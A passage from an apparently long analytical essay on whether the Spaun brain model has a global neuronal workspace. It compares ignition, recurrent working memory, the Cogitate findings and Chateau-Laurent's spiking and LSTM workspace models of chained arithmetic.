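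Spaun's answers can also look all-or-none because it writes either a digit or a dash, so even a memory that fades gradually produces one of a few distinct responses. When Eliasmith and colleagues asked Spaun for the digit at position zero of a list, a position that doesn't exist, it gave no answer and then performed the next task normally. They attribute its errors partly to noise and to interference between similar memories, both of which can vary smoothly. To find out whether an abrupt change occurred before the response, one would have to look at the vectors inside the model.

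### The dispute over ignition

Spaun's lack of ignition matters less if conscious access doesn't require ignition. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, published by the Cogitate Consortium in *Nature* in 2025, is the most prominent challenge to that requirement. The consortium had supporters of the rival theories agree on their predictions in advance. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the way a system's parts affect one another as a whole, and locates it mainly towards the back of the cortex.

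The consortium showed clearly visible images for varying lengths of time to 256 people and recorded their brain activity with three methods. Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it disappeared, because both events change what a person sees. The second burst was generally missing. The inferior frontal cortex carried information about what people saw, and its synchrony with early visual areas depended on the content. But the prefrontal cortex represented some features of the images poorly. The results also went against integrated information theory, which had predicted lasting synchrony within the back of the cortex.

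Poor measurement is unlikely to explain the missing burst. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a critique of how researchers test theories of consciousness, points out that other regions responded clearly when the image disappeared. The same prefrontal sites had also responded strongly when it appeared.

Workspace theorists have published their own reading of the data. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, a plan for related experiments on monkeys and mice, contains one reply they could give. In that plan, the theory makes no strong prediction about the end of a stimulus, because an animal with no reason to attend to the ending may not notice it. The same could be true of people who watch an image whose duration doesn't matter to them. This reply is reasonable, but supporters of the theory had agreed to the prediction for humans beforehand.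 If they excuse its failure by saying that people didn't notice the image end, they need independent evidence for that.

The Cogitate result also doesn't affect part of the older evidence. Every image was easy to see, so the experiment didn't test what happens as a stimulus crosses the threshold of visibility. The result does count against the claim that each change in what someone consciously sees ignites the prefrontal cortex. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that ignited prefrontal activity codes everything the person sees.

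A separate dispute is whether the P3 depends on reporting. People in the masking experiment had to judge every digit, so the P3 might reflect preparation for the judgement. *Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks* found that the P3 and other late, lasting signals depended on the report, while the signals that accompanied seeing without a report were early and brief. One of the early signals was the visual awareness negativity, which appears over the back of the head at about 200 milliseconds. *Towards a bridge between intracerebral and surface EEG signatures of conscious report* describes it as a proposed marker of felt experience.

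By contrast, Sergent and colleagues found that trials split into two clusters whether or not people had to report the sounds. The two findings may be compatible, because the P3 is one particular wave, and a brain could settle into one of two states without producing it. The findings also involve different senses, and neither is enough to show whether seeing without reporting is all-or-none.

Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues (2025), including the workspace researchers Dehaene and Sergent, modelled the mechanism in more detail in *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access*. They simulated 40 areas of the macaque cortex, using measured connections between them, and injected a current of varying strength into the primary visual area for 50 milliseconds. Activity there rose roughly in proportion to the current and soon returned to its starting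 level. In one prefrontal area, activity either reached a high level after about 200 milliseconds or fell back. The high level was the same for weak and strong currents, but weak ones produced it on about 20% of trials and strong ones on about 80%.

A simplified version of their model, with one excitatory and one inhibitory group, works much like the self-exciting unit. Without a stimulus, its activity settles near 0 or near 0.5, depending on whether it starts below or above a point near 0.2. The stimulus temporarily removes the low state, so activity starts to climb. If it has passed 0.2 when the stimulus ends, it continues to the high state; otherwise it falls back to the low one.

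Klatzmann and colleagues also checked a prediction of the full model, which ignited properly only when the ratio of slow NMDA receptors to fast AMPA receptors was higher in sensory areas than in association areas. Receptor measurements across the macaque cortex show this pattern, which supports the model as an account of how the cortex behaves. The match is weaker evidence that the high state is conscious, because Klatzmann and colleagues counted a stimulus as detected when it produced lasting activity in the prefrontal area.

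Like the macaque model, Spaun uses both fast and slow receptors, with the slow ones on connections from a group of neurons back to itself. In the macaque model, fast receptors carry a stimulus forward, and slow ones on feedback connections between areas shape and sustain the ignited network. Ignition also depends on which areas excite one another and how strongly. Spaun's published design describes no comparable set of excitatory loops linking many of its subsystems.

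How much a lack of ignition counts against Spaun depends on whether ignition is part of what a workspace is. If it is, a model whose routing never ignites has no neuronal workspace, however widely it sends its contents. If ignition is only a common sign of access in brains, its absence is evidence against a workspace, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often systems with and without a workspace ignite. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of systems with a workspace ignite and 20% of other systems do. Finding no ignition then divides the odds of a workspace by 16, because 5% of the first group and 80% of the second fail to ignite. If only 60% of systems with a workspace ignite, the same finding halves the odds.

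Finding ignition would still be weak evidence for a global workspace, because very simple systems can also produce a jump. The single equation above does, and so does the circuit that keeps a thermostat from flickering on and off. A jump starts to distinguish a workspace from a switch only when it spreads widely and carries content that the receiving parts can use.

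## Whether activity sustains itself after the input ends

Each digit appears for 150 milliseconds, and Spaun may draw it seconds later, so something in the model has to hold the digit in the meantime. The gates can't do this, because they only pass on what arrives. But Spaun does have something like reverberation, the mutual excitation that keeps a content active in the neuronal workspace. In their supplement, Eliasmith and colleagues describe all of Spaun's working memories as recurrent attractor networks, groups of neurons that feed their activity back to themselves and so tend to stay in the state they have reached. The subsystem that works out transformations is a similar network, which uses its feedback to keep a running average.

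Some of Spaun's activity therefore outlasts the input that caused it, but the neuronal theory requires more. Gaillard and colleagues describe the required condition as self-sustained "coherent activity that involves many neurons distributed throughout the brain". Whether Spaun meets it depends on what the model's feedback holds and how much of the model helps hold it.

### How feedback holds a value

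Let x be the strength of a content in a group of neurons. The group receives its own output back, multiplied by a feedback weight g, along with any input u from elsewhere:

τ dx/dt = −x + gx + u

The first term is the fading of the current at the synapses, which have time constant τ. The second is the feedback that replaces some of what fades. When the input ends, u is zero and the equation becomes

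τ dx/dt = −(1 − g)x

so x fades exponentially with a time constant of τ/(1 − g). Spaun's recurrent connections use slow NMDA receptors, for which τ is 50 milliseconds. The last column of the table gives the strength left after 1.5 seconds, the time between the first digit and the question mark in the earlier example of the list 4, 3, 2, 6.

| Feedback weight g | Time constant of the memory | Strength left after 1.5 seconds |
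|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 ms | almost none |
| 0.9 | 500 ms | 5% |
| 0.98 | 2.5 s | 55% |
| 0.99 | 5 s | 74% |
| 1 | no decay | 100% |
| 1.01 | grows | 135% |

According to Eliasmith and colleagues, Spaun's working memory decays with a time constant of about 5 seconds. This corresponds to a feedback weight of about 0.99, though they don't report the weight, and this calculation treats several memory networks as one. Slow receptors make the memory last longer. With the 10-millisecond receptors that Spaun uses for most other connections, the same weight would give a time constant of only about 1 second.

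The table also shows a weakness of this kind of memory. A 1% change in the feedback can double the decay time, halve it or stop the decay altogether. Singh and Eliasmith studied this problem in *Higher-Dimensional Neurons Explain the Tuning and Dynamics of Working Memory Cells*, using the circuit that Spaun's memories are based on. Random errors in the connection weights did little harm because they partly cancel out across the group, and the average squared error fell in proportion to the number of neurons. A bias that shifted all the weights in the same direction would be more serious, but Singh and Eliasmith knew of no experiment that suggested such a bias in real networks.

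Singh and Eliasmith built the circuit to explain recordings from monkeys that had to compare two vibrations 3 to 6 seconds apart. During the wait, the activity of most of the recorded prefrontal neurons ramped up or down, even though the monkey had to remember a fixed frequency. They reproduced this by having each neuron respond to a combination of the remembered frequency and a signal that grew with time. The memory was the value the whole group represented, which could stay constant while individual neurons changed their firing.

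### A list as one sum

Spaun's list memory applies this kind of feedback to a sum of digits, each bound to its position, so all the digits in a list share the same neurons. Eliasmith and colleagues contrast this with models that give working memory a fixed number of separate slots. The drawback of sharing is that unbinding one position gives the digit stored there plus noise from the other items.

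A simple sum treats all positions alike, so it can't explain why both people and Spaun recall the ends of a list best. Spaun adds the list through two pathways that decay at different rates. Choo and Eliasmith, in *A Spiking Neuron Model of Serial-Order Recall*, had tested this approach in a smaller model two years earlier. One of its two memories imitates rehearsal by strengthening everything already stored by 30% whenever a new item arrives, which favours early items. The other is an input buffer whose older contents fade, which favours recent ones. If the buffer lost half its strength with each new item (a figure chosen here for illustration), the weights for a four-item list would be:

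| Position | Rehearsal memory | Input buffer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.20 | 0.13 | 2.32 |
| Second | 1.69 | 0.25 | 1.94 |
| Third | 1.30 | 0.50 | 1.80 |
| Fourth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The third item is the weakest, and weaker items are easier to confuse with others. In an example run that Choo and Eliasmith published, the model recalled the first, second and fourth items correctly but got the third wrong.

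Spaun's recall also resembles human recall. Eliasmith and colleagues compared 40 instances of the model, each with randomly chosen neurons, with people who had to remember digits shown in quick succession. Of the 22 human averages, one for each position in lists of four to seven items, 17 fell within the model's 95% confidence intervals. About 21 would be expected to if the model's true accuracy equalled the human average at every position. The match is close but not perfect, and it is more impressive because earlier work with this approach reproduced seven memory experiments after fitting only two parameters.

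These results support Spaun's account of how a list fades and how its items interfere with one another. They are not evidence of a workspace, because the list memory can produce them without vision, reward evaluation or most of the rest of the model. Rehearsal could have involved more of the model. Choo and Eliasmith suggested an improved version that would decode each stored item and encode it again between presentations. A digit would then leave memory and return to it, which would be closer to reverberation between areas. Spaun's published design includes two rates of decay but no such cycle.

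### Any strength, or on and off

The equation for Spaun's memory is almost the same as the one for the self-exciting unit used earlier to explain ignition, but the feedback differs. The self-exciting unit receives a fixed boost once its activity passes a threshold, whereas Spaun's memory receives feedback proportional to what it already holds.

If inputs leave contents of strength 0.3 and 0.6 in two memories with a feedback weight of 1, the memories will still hold those values a minute later, apart from noise. With a weight of 0.99, the contents fall to about 0.22 and 0.44 after 1.5 seconds, so the second is still twice as strong as the first. The self-exciting unit settles at 0 or 0.8 and loses any record of how strong its input was. A workspace state is more like the self-exciting unit, because a content either is sustained by the network or dies away.

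Spaun's minimum viewing time may also differ from the minimum duration that Gaillard and colleagues include, along with a minimum intensity, in their conditions for conscious access. Eliasmith and colleagues report that Spaun has to see an image for at least 150 milliseconds to encode it into working memory. If the memory approaches its input with the 50-millisecond time constant of its synapses, it gets 63% of the way there in 50 milliseconds and 95% in 150. The memory would then build up gradually, without a threshold at which it switches on. A brief image would leave a weak trace instead of none, and 150 milliseconds would be the time needed for a usable memory.

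The contrast is less clear in real networks. A memory that should hold any value can drift towards a few preferred ones, because neurons only approximate the required feedback. One of Singh and Eliasmith's circuits drifted rapidly to one of a few resting points in simulations with up to 3,000 neurons, though a different arrangement, with separate groups for frequency and time, was highly stable. Conversely, a network made of on/off groups can behave almost like a graded memory. In a model by Miller and colleagues that Singh and Eliasmith describe, each memory network has 12 groups of neurons that can each be on or off, and turning on more groups represents a larger value.

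Spaun's occasional drift would therefore not show that it ignites, and a workspace could in principle use groups of neurons that switch on and off to represent something graded. Spaun's memories differ from ignition because a weak version of a content can stay weak, at least approximately. The digits in a list also persist together without suppressing one another, although they interfere at recall. This is compatible with Baars's theory, which allows a few items at once, but not with the version of ignition in which neurons for the current content inhibit those for its rivals.

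### Gamma activity during the delay

A comparison with brain recordings in the supplement might seem to favour reverberation. Eliasmith and colleagues analysed spikes from the working memory model as other researchers had analysed spikes from the parietal cortex of macaques during a memory task. In both, low-frequency activity appeared with the stimulus. Activity then shifted to higher frequencies during the delay, mainly in the gamma range, which begins at about 30 cycles per second, and fell after the response.

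This is a real similarity, and the modellers didn't add an oscillator to obtain it. But workspace theorists would expect gamma activity from feedback within one area. Signals between distant areas take time to arrive, so those areas have difficulty synchronising at high frequencies. A gamma cycle at 40 per second lasts 25 milliseconds, while a beta cycle at 20 per second lasts 50. Gaillard and colleagues therefore cite theoretical work that associates beta with synchrony between distant areas and gamma with local feedback, even for stimuli that people don't see.

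Their recordings fit this division. Even the masked words, which produced no coherent activity between distant areas, increased gamma activity. Visible words produced four changes together:

- longer-lasting voltage changes, especially in the prefrontal cortex
- a large increase in gamma activity
- more synchrony between distant areas in the beta range
- more long-range Granger causality, a measure of how well past activity in one area predicts later activity in another

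Spaun's supplement reports a counterpart only to the second of these, the one that unseen words also produced to some degree. *Towards a bridge between intracerebral and surface EEG signatures of conscious report* gives another reason for caution, because beta and gamma activity at one frontal scalp electrode was higher before targets that participants then failed to see. More activity at these frequencies is therefore not by itself a sign of access.

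Some of Spaun's gamma activity may not depend on neurons influencing one another. A neuron that fires at regular intervals 50 times a second produces a spectral peak at 50 cycles per second, whatever its neighbours do. Eliasmith and colleagues acknowledge that Spaun's neurons fire faster and more regularly than real ones, so regular firing could account for part of the match. Comparing the timing of activity in different subsystems would be more informative than measuring the frequencies within one.

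### Within one area or between several

How long activity lasts can't show whether one area sustains it or several do. Suppose that two groups of neurons, a and b, have no feedback of their own but excite each other with weight g:

τ da/dt = −a + gb

τ db/dt = −b + ga

If both groups start at the same strength, each fades with a time constant of τ/(1 − g), as a single group with feedback does. With g = 0.9 and τ = 50 milliseconds, both arrangements hold a content for about 500 milliseconds.

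Cutting the connection from a to b makes activity in b fade within about 50 milliseconds, and activity in a soon fades too because it no longer gets input from b. A single group that sustains itself would stay active if it lost its connections to other groups. Any difference between the paired groups also fades, with a time constant of τ/(1 + g), or about 26 milliseconds, so a change in one quickly changes the other.

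That second property explains why the location of the feedback matters in the neuronal theory. When frontal, parietal and sensory areas sustain a content together, the loop that keeps it active also makes it available to all of them. Spaun's memory, by contrast, can hold a 4 for seconds while other subsystems contain no trace of it. The rest of the model gets access only when a rule opens a gate.

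In Gaillard and colleagues' data, the effects of masked words lasted 60 milliseconds on average, compared with 378 for visible words. Masked words affected 6 of 19 frontal recording sites, and visible words affected 18. The difference partly reflects how degraded the masked words were, and doctors had chosen the sites for medical reasons, leaving much of the prefrontal and parietal cortex unsampled. Even so, the activity produced by visible words both lasted longer and spread further. Spaun's memory easily lasts longer than 378 milliseconds, but its activity does not spread as widely.

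A defender of the workspace reading might point to the brain regions that Spaun's parts are named after. Eliasmith and colleagues say that its working memory functions cover large portions of the prefrontal and parietal cortex, where the theory places much of the workspace. If those regions hold a digit through feedback, Spaun may seem to have the reverberation that the theory describes.

The brain-area names given to Spaun's components don't establish that activity reverberates between those areas. Eliasmith and colleagues assigned the names by matching each component's function with findings about a brain area. Their table assigns the posterior parietal cortex to temporary storage, particularly of visual information, and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex to storage and manipulation related to control. These assignments are reasonable, but swapping the two labels wouldn't change any simulated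 spike. Reverberation would require excitatory connections in both directions, strong enough that each area helped to keep the other's content active. The supplement describes the feedback as a property of the individual memory networks and doesn't report such a loop between them.

Even recordings from the right brain area may not show what sustains activity there. Singh and Eliasmith described four circuits that could produce the firing patterns seen in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex. In one, the prefrontal neurons only combine signals from elsewhere and don't sustain activity themselves. They note that "working memory" would then be the wrong name for what the area does. Buneo (2003) also considered the mechanism behind lasting activity unclear and thought it might differ between brain regions. A match between Spaun's memory and prefrontal recordings is therefore compatible with either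 local or distributed feedback in the brain, and it doesn't make the model's local feedback distributed.

Gaillard and colleagues refer to a distinction between preconscious and conscious processing that suits Spaun better. Preconscious processing could become conscious but hasn't yet, and its synchrony stays within local loops in the visual and temporal cortex. In conscious processing, synchrony links distant areas. Spaun's stored digits resemble the preconscious case because local feedback maintains them and they are ready for use, although this feedback is in memory rather than the visual system.

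Gaillard and colleagues describe an unresolved debate in which one side holds that local feedback is enough for felt experience, without distant areas joining in. Spaun still fits awkwardly with recurrent processing theory, which emphasises feedback during perception, because its clearest feedback begins after it has recognised the digit. The published account of its visual hierarchy describes successive stages of compression, only the last of which is simulated in spiking neurons.

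### A rule that keeps winning

The larger loop through the cortex, basal ganglia and thalamus can also stay in one mode for a long time. During a list task, a stored task state presumably keeps the same rule selected, and that rule keeps the storage gate open as successive digits appear and disappear.

This persistence doesn't depend on a regular rhythm of input. Eliasmith and colleagues say that changing the rhythm causes only the expected ill effects, such as memory decay, and they attribute the lack of others to the stability of the attractor networks. Spaun can keep representing that it is storing a list until the next digit arrives.

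The mode could persist in the larger loop in either of two ways. The task memory could hold a vector such as STORE through its own feedback, while the winning rule only reads it. Silencing the basal ganglia would then close the gate but leave STORE in memory. Alternatively, the rule could send STORE back to the task memory on every cycle. The vector would then depend on activity passing through the cortex, basal ganglia and thalamus, and would fade if the loop were interrupted. This second arrangement would be a sort of distributed reverberation, because sustaining the state would require several structures working together.

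The published descriptions support the first arrangement. They describe memory components that keep task states stable, but no rules that have to refresh those states. The stored state opens a gate, and the larger loop keeps it open.

Even the second arrangement would sustain only a setting, not the digits. The same STORE vector persists, the same rule wins and the same gate stays open whether the list is 4 3 2 6 or 1 1 5 0. An observer who recorded only the basal ganglia during storage could perhaps tell that Spaun was storing a list, but could not tell from the winning rule which digits were in it. The digits last because the list memory feeds back to itself.

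STORE doesn't count as a content here, and neither does the 3 in the task area that makes Spaun repeat the list, because both work much like the backstage contexts in Baars's theatre. They determine which digits move and where, and none of the published rules makes STORE something that Spaun can report or reason about. People can be conscious of what they are trying to do, but they can also keep to a task without thinking about it, and the task then works like a context.

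Counting is the closest Spaun comes to sustaining a content through the larger loop. Spaun represents each number as the previous one convolved with a fixed vector, so TWO = ONE ⊗ ADDONE. To count, it presumably takes a total from memory, applies this operation and stores the result, while the basal ganglia check whether to continue. The digit leaves memory and returns as the next digit, so the larger loop sustains the process of counting, but each total still relies on feedback within its own memory between steps.

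## A model that adds a workspace to Spaun's architecture

When Spaun counts, each step works on the result of the one before. People chain steps too, and some evidence suggests that they can do so only with things they consciously see. *A spiking neural architecture for conscious chaining of mental operations* (Chateau-Laurent, Eliasmith and Thill, 2020) describes a new model based on that evidence. Like Spaun, the model uses semantic pointers and a basal ganglia router, but it also has a separate global workspace. Most of the detail is in Chateau-Laurent's master's thesis, *Flexible serial processing in networks of spiking neurons* (2020), which Eliasmith co-supervised.

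The three researchers wanted to know how a neural model with a workspace could perform multi-step tasks and match human behaviour. They did not set out to assess Spaun, so anything their model implies about Spaun is an inference.

### Adding two, then comparing with five

In *The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations* (2009), Sackur and Dehaene showed people one of the digits 2, 4, 6 and 8. In the simple task, people said whether the digit was smaller or larger than 5. In the chained tasks, they added or subtracted 2 and then compared the result with 5. The digits wrapped round, so 8 plus 2 gave 2.

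Chateau-Laurent reports that people took 85 milliseconds longer on chained trials. Two smaller effects are more informative about how they did the task. In the simple task, people were slower with 4 and 6 than with 2 and 8, a distance effect. In the chained tasks, they were slower when the original digit and the result fell on opposite sides of 5, as when 4 becomes 6. This congruence effect suggests that the comparison received more than the result of the sum.

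A priming experiment suggested an explanation. People saw one digit, on which they had to perform a sum, and then, after a variable delay, a second digit to compare with 5. At short delays, they answered faster if both digits were on the same side of 5. At longer delays, they answered faster if the second digit was on the same side as the result of the sum. The comparison apparently starts on the raw digit and switches to the result once that is ready, so even a chain of two steps runs partly in parallel.

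The last experiment masked the digits. When people did not consciously see a digit, they could still name it, add to it or compare it with 5 more accurately than by guessing, but they did no better than chance on the chained tasks. Sackur and Dehaene concluded that chaining depends on conscious control. Workspace theory offers a reason, which is that chaining requires a result to pass from the process that computed it to another that can use it, and a workspace provides that transfer.

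Dehaene later co-wrote a paper with a less demanding explanation, *How Awareness Changes the Relative Weights of Evidence During Human Decision-Making* (de Lange, van Gaal and colleagues, 2011). Participants saw five arrows in a row and said which way most of them pointed. They were right on 60% of trials with strong masking and 81% when the arrows were easy to see. They combined the barely visible arrows over more than a second, but weighted each one equally. With visible arrows, they gave the last one less weight if the earlier ones had already made the answer clear. De Lange and colleagues suggested that the same decision process handles both kinds of arrow, and that the masked ones provide too little evidence to reach its threshold. Similarly, in the digit experiment, the first step might never finish for an unseen digit, even if the route to the second is open.

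Chained performance might also look like chance because combining two weak steps leaves an even smaller advantage over guessing. Suppose, with invented figures, that people add 2 to an unseen digit correctly on 35% of trials, where guessing would give 25%, and place an unseen digit on the correct side of 5 on 60%. If each step were as accurate in a chain as it is alone, and wrong sums were evenly spread, the final answer would be right about 51% of the time. Distinguishing that from guessing would take several thousand trials.

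The masking result is therefore only suggestive evidence that chaining needs a workspace. The evidence that chaining takes extra time is stronger. Fan, Singh and colleagues (2011), in *The cost of serially chaining two cognitive operations*, compared chained tasks with pairs of independent tasks and found that chaining added a delay beyond the usual delay from doing two tasks in sequence.

### Processors, gates and a router

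The model has five specialised modules, called processors. Visual supplies the digit, Add and Subtract change it by 2, Compare checks it against 5, and Motor gives the answer. The model's input and output are much simpler than Spaun's. Chateau-Laurent gives Visual the digit's semantic pointer directly, so Visual does no image processing. Motor has no arm to control.

Add and Subtract work by lookup. Each has a small group of neurons for every digit it recognises, and an active group produces the pointer for the answer. The feedback within these groups is weak, so their contents soon fade. Chateau-Laurent regards this rapid fading as typical of unconscious processing. Each answer comes with an extra vector, ON, which signals to the router that a result is ready.

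Compare accumulates evidence for "more" or "less" until it reaches a threshold. It also receives input directly from Visual, bypassing the workspace. Chateau-Laurent added this direct connection to reproduce the congruence effect, since it lets the comparison begin on the raw digit.

Two gates control the exchange of information between a processor and the workspace. One sets how strongly the processor's output enters the competition, and the other sets how much of the workspace's content the processor receives. The Visual processor has no path from the workspace, and the Motor processor has no path to it. Chateau-Laurent says this simplification may not hold in real brains.

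The router sets the gates using the same kind of loop as Spaun. One of its nine rules keeps the router idle when no other rule matches well enough. Most of the others are "get" rules, which bring a processor's output into the workspace, and "set" rules, which send the workspace's content to a processor. One working memory records which rule ran last, and another holds the task, which Chateau-Laurent enters by hand.

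Suppose the task is to add 2 and the digit is 4. A fixation cross appears for 250 milliseconds and triggers the rule that opens the gate from Visual. The 4 then appears for 29 milliseconds and replaces the cross in the workspace. The next rule sends the 4 to Add, which produces a 6 and signals that it is ready. Another rule then replaces the 4 in the workspace with the 6. The router sends the 6 to Compare, collects the answer MORE and passes it to Motor. Meanwhile, the direct connection has been giving Compare some evidence for "less", because the original digit was 4.

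The router selects six rules on this trial, compared with four in the simple task.

### The workspace equation

The workspace has a group of neurons for each content it could hold. With slightly changed symbols, the activity g_j of the group for content j follows

0.01 dg_j/dt = I_j + Θ·H(g_j) − Σ_i β_ij g_i

where g_j can't fall below zero. The terms are as follows:

- I_j is the input for content j, added up over all the processors whose gates let it through.
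- Θ·H(g_j) is the self-excitation. H is the same step from 0 to 1 as in the self-exciting unit, but with its threshold at zero, so any active group gives itself a fixed boost of Θ.
- Σ_i β_ij g_i is the inhibition from every active group, including group j itself. The weight β_ij is normally 1, but the modeller can set it to 0 for two contents that should be able to coexist.
- The 0.01 on the left is a time constant of 10 milliseconds.

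The workspace sends out H(g_j) times the content's pointer, so a content leaves at full strength however weakly it entered.

In Chateau-Laurent's demonstration, the content D1 has a constant input of 0.2, and the self-excitation Θ is also 0.2. With no rival active, D1 settles at 0.4, where its inhibition of itself balances the sum of these two terms. The input to a second content, D2, starts at zero and slowly rises. While D2 is inactive, it gets no self-excitation and D1 inhibits it by 0.4, so an input of 0.39 leaves it inactive. When the input reaches 0.41, D2 is active and gains its own self-excitation of 0.2. According to the equation, D2 then settles at 0.61, and D1 falls to zero in about 40 milliseconds.

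If D1's input stops before D2 gets that far, D1 falls to 0.2 and stays there, because its self-excitation alone sustains it. Its output doesn't change, but it becomes easier to displace, since a rival now needs only a little more than 0.2.

This is much closer to ignition than anything in Spaun's published routing. The workspace's activity jumps, takes a different state for each content, and outlasts its input. Its threshold is unusual, though, because it depends entirely on what the workspace already holds. If the workspace is empty, nothing inhibits a new input, and under the equation as written, any positive input switches its group on. People, by contrast, fail to see a sufficiently faint digit even when nothing else occupies their attention.

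Setting some of the inhibition weights to zero lets several contents form a coalition, in which they share the workspace without competing. In another demonstration, the workspace holds the sight and the sound of a cat, each with an input of 0.2. Together they inhibit any rival by 0.8, so memories and plans about a dog need more than that to take over. Chateau-Laurent predicts from this that a larger conscious coalition should be harder to displace. Processors can also cooperate by sending the same content. If two each send D2 with a strength of 0.25, the total of 0.5 displaces D1, which neither could do alone.

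These demonstrations show real competition between contents. In the arithmetic tasks, however, which content enters the workspace depends mainly on which rule has already won in the router, as it does in Spaun. Only one rule wins at a time, so normally only one processor has an open gate into the workspace. The rule also multiplies that processor's output by 20, a value Chateau-Laurent chose to push the output above the threshold. In theory, even a content with a strength of 0.03 would arrive at 0.6 and displace D1.

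When new content takes over, the average voltage inside the workspace neurons rises and falls in a wave that resembles the P3. The resemblance is mostly in shape, and Chateau-Laurent did not simulate scalp recordings. Counting P3 waves could distinguish this model from Zylberberg and colleagues' 2011 proposal, in which each rule ignites. A processing step uses one "set" rule and one "get" rule, so that proposal predicts two P3 waves per step. Chateau-Laurent's model predicts one, when the result enters the workspace.

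### How well the model matches people

Chateau-Laurent adjusted five parameters to fit the median response times for the four digits in each of the three tasks. One was the strength of the direct connection from Visual to Compare. Another was a fixed delay to account for seeing and moving, which the model leaves out. This delay was 257 milliseconds in the best fit. The table compares people with the best-fitting model.

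| Effect on response time | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Chained tasks compared with the simple task | 85 ms slower | 94 ms slower |
| Digits near 5 compared with digits far from it | 36 ms slower | 15 ms slower |
| Digit and result on opposite sides of 5 compared with the same side | 20 ms slower | 14 ms slower |

All three effects go in the right direction, but the distance effect is less than half its human size. Chateau-Laurent tuned the model on these same response times, so the fit is less impressive than a prediction would be. The human figures are also in some doubt. Chateau-Laurent says in a footnote that they differ from those in the original paper, and that consulting its first author did not explain why.

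The final comparison used 30 simulated participants, which were copies of the model with different random settings. Chateau-Laurent excluded three because they never answered correctly on the chained-subtraction task. One copy in ten therefore couldn't do a task the model was built for, though an experimenter might well exclude a human participant for the same reason.

One statistical test found no significant difference between the response-time patterns of people and the model, but a separate test did find a difference in the distance effect. Chateau-Laurent calls the first result strong evidence that the model is valid, which overstates it, because failing to detect a difference doesn't show that the patterns are the same.

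The model doesn't reproduce the human pattern of errors. People made more mistakes when the digit and the result were on opposite sides of 5, while the model made more when they were on the same side. A second round of fitting, which included the error rates, didn't fix this. Chateau-Laurent suspects the cause is Compare, which never loses the evidence it has accumulated and needs a manual reset at the start of each trial. A version that gradually lost evidence, or that had to reset itself, might make mistakes more like people's.

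The best match, the extra time that chaining takes, may come more from the router than from the workspace. A chained trial needs two more rules than a simple one, so the extra 94 milliseconds comes to 47 per rule. That is within the 34 to 73 milliseconds per cycle that Stewart and colleagues measured for the same kind of loop without a workspace. Chateau-Laurent didn't test a version in which Add passes its result straight to Compare through a gate, so the response times don't show that the workspace was necessary.

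Chateau-Laurent also did not simulate the masking experiment, leaving it for future work on the grounds that the model's design is already compatible with the result. This omission is significant because people's failure to chain unseen digits was the main reason for connecting chaining with consciousness. The model might not fail in the same way, because its gates strongly amplify faint content.

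A final test measured how long a chain of additions the model could sustain. The model started at zero and repeatedly added 1, with about a quarter of a second for each step. It completed 50 additions on 82% of trials with 128-dimensional pointers, 52% with 96 dimensions and 4% with 64. An 82% success rate over 50 steps implies that each step succeeds about 99.6% of the time. Chateau-Laurent found that multiplying a constant success rate per step predicted the results for other chain lengths well. Errors therefore don't seem to build up along the chain, probably because the lookup and the workspace both restore each digit to a clean pointer.

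This is good evidence that the mechanism is robust, but weaker evidence that it is flexible, because each addition had its own processor, which recognised only one number. The model passed a result through 50 of these processors in turn and never had to determine how many times to use the same one.

### Learning when to open the gates

Chateau-Laurent returned to that problem five years later in *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace* (Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen, 2025), which describes a network that learns when to open its gates. Its router is an LSTM, a standard artificial network with a memory for sequences. The network doesn't use spiking neurons or a model of the basal ganglia.

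The task is to add two numbers and report the last digit of the sum. The router receives the first number, and an input module receives the second. The network also has an incrementer, which adds 1 to whatever the workspace holds, and an output module. To compute 3 + 2, the router should open the input gate once, use the incrementer three times and then open the output gate.

The router learned this sequence from the correct sums alone. In the simpler version, each digit was a list of ten numbers with a 1 in the place for that digit, and the incrementer was hand-designed. This version was right on 100% of test cases. A harder version, which used images of handwritten digits and a learned incrementer, was 90.0% accurate, and its router often kept incrementing after it had given the answer. For this version, Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen first had to train the incrementer by supplying the correct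 sequence of gates, and only then let the router learn that sequence for itself.

They also left some values of the first number, such as 8 and 9, out of training and tested the simpler version on them. It beat both a plain LSTM and a Transformer, the design behind most language models, in all but one comparison. Its answers took longer when the first number was larger, as expected if it was counting, while the other two networks seemed to have memorised the sums. Some of this advantage came from the design, because the workspace network already had a working incrementer and had to learn only how often to use it, while the other two had to learn addition from scratch.

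This workspace has no self-excitation. At each step, its content is the gate-weighted sum of what the modules send, and earlier content survives only if a module sends it back. In the simpler version, content that enters at half strength stays at half strength or less, so it behaves like content that passes through Spaun's gates. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen still call their model a global workspace, though they say it captures only "some basic aspects" of the theory.

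### Is Spaun one component short?

The table compares the three models. The entries for Spaun are inferences from its published design.

| | Spaun (2012) | Chateau-Laurent's spiking model (2020) | Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen's network (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do routed contents pass through one shared store? | no | yes, apart from the direct path to Compare | yes |
| Does self-excitation hold a content at full strength? | no | yes | no |
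| Does the store send contents back to vision? | no shared store | no | not during the task |
| What determines the routing? | cues, task state and intermediate results | the task, the last rule, "ready" signals and the fixation cross | the first number |

Eliasmith and his colleagues added a workspace to Spaun's architecture, which might suggest that routing alone was not one. The thesis gives this some support. It requires a workspace to hold one coalition at a time, maintain it without input and ignite, and assigns these functions to a network outside the router. Chateau-Laurent also writes that in the model "conscious content is not directly linked to the production system", meaning the rules.

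But this mainly shows how the modellers understood the theory. Anyone who builds a model of global workspace theory is likely to include a part called the workspace, even if another arrangement could do the same job. A fair test would run the model on the arithmetic tasks with and without the added workspace. Spaun counts using a router and a few memories, which suggests that a model can chain steps without the added workspace.

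The other inference, that adding this one component would give Spaun a global workspace, is only partly right. A shared store would supply the common pool that Spaun lacks, and self-excitation would supply the jump and the on/off persistence that its graded memories lack. But Spaun's eight components would also need gates to and from the store, and a transfer that now takes one rule would usually take two.

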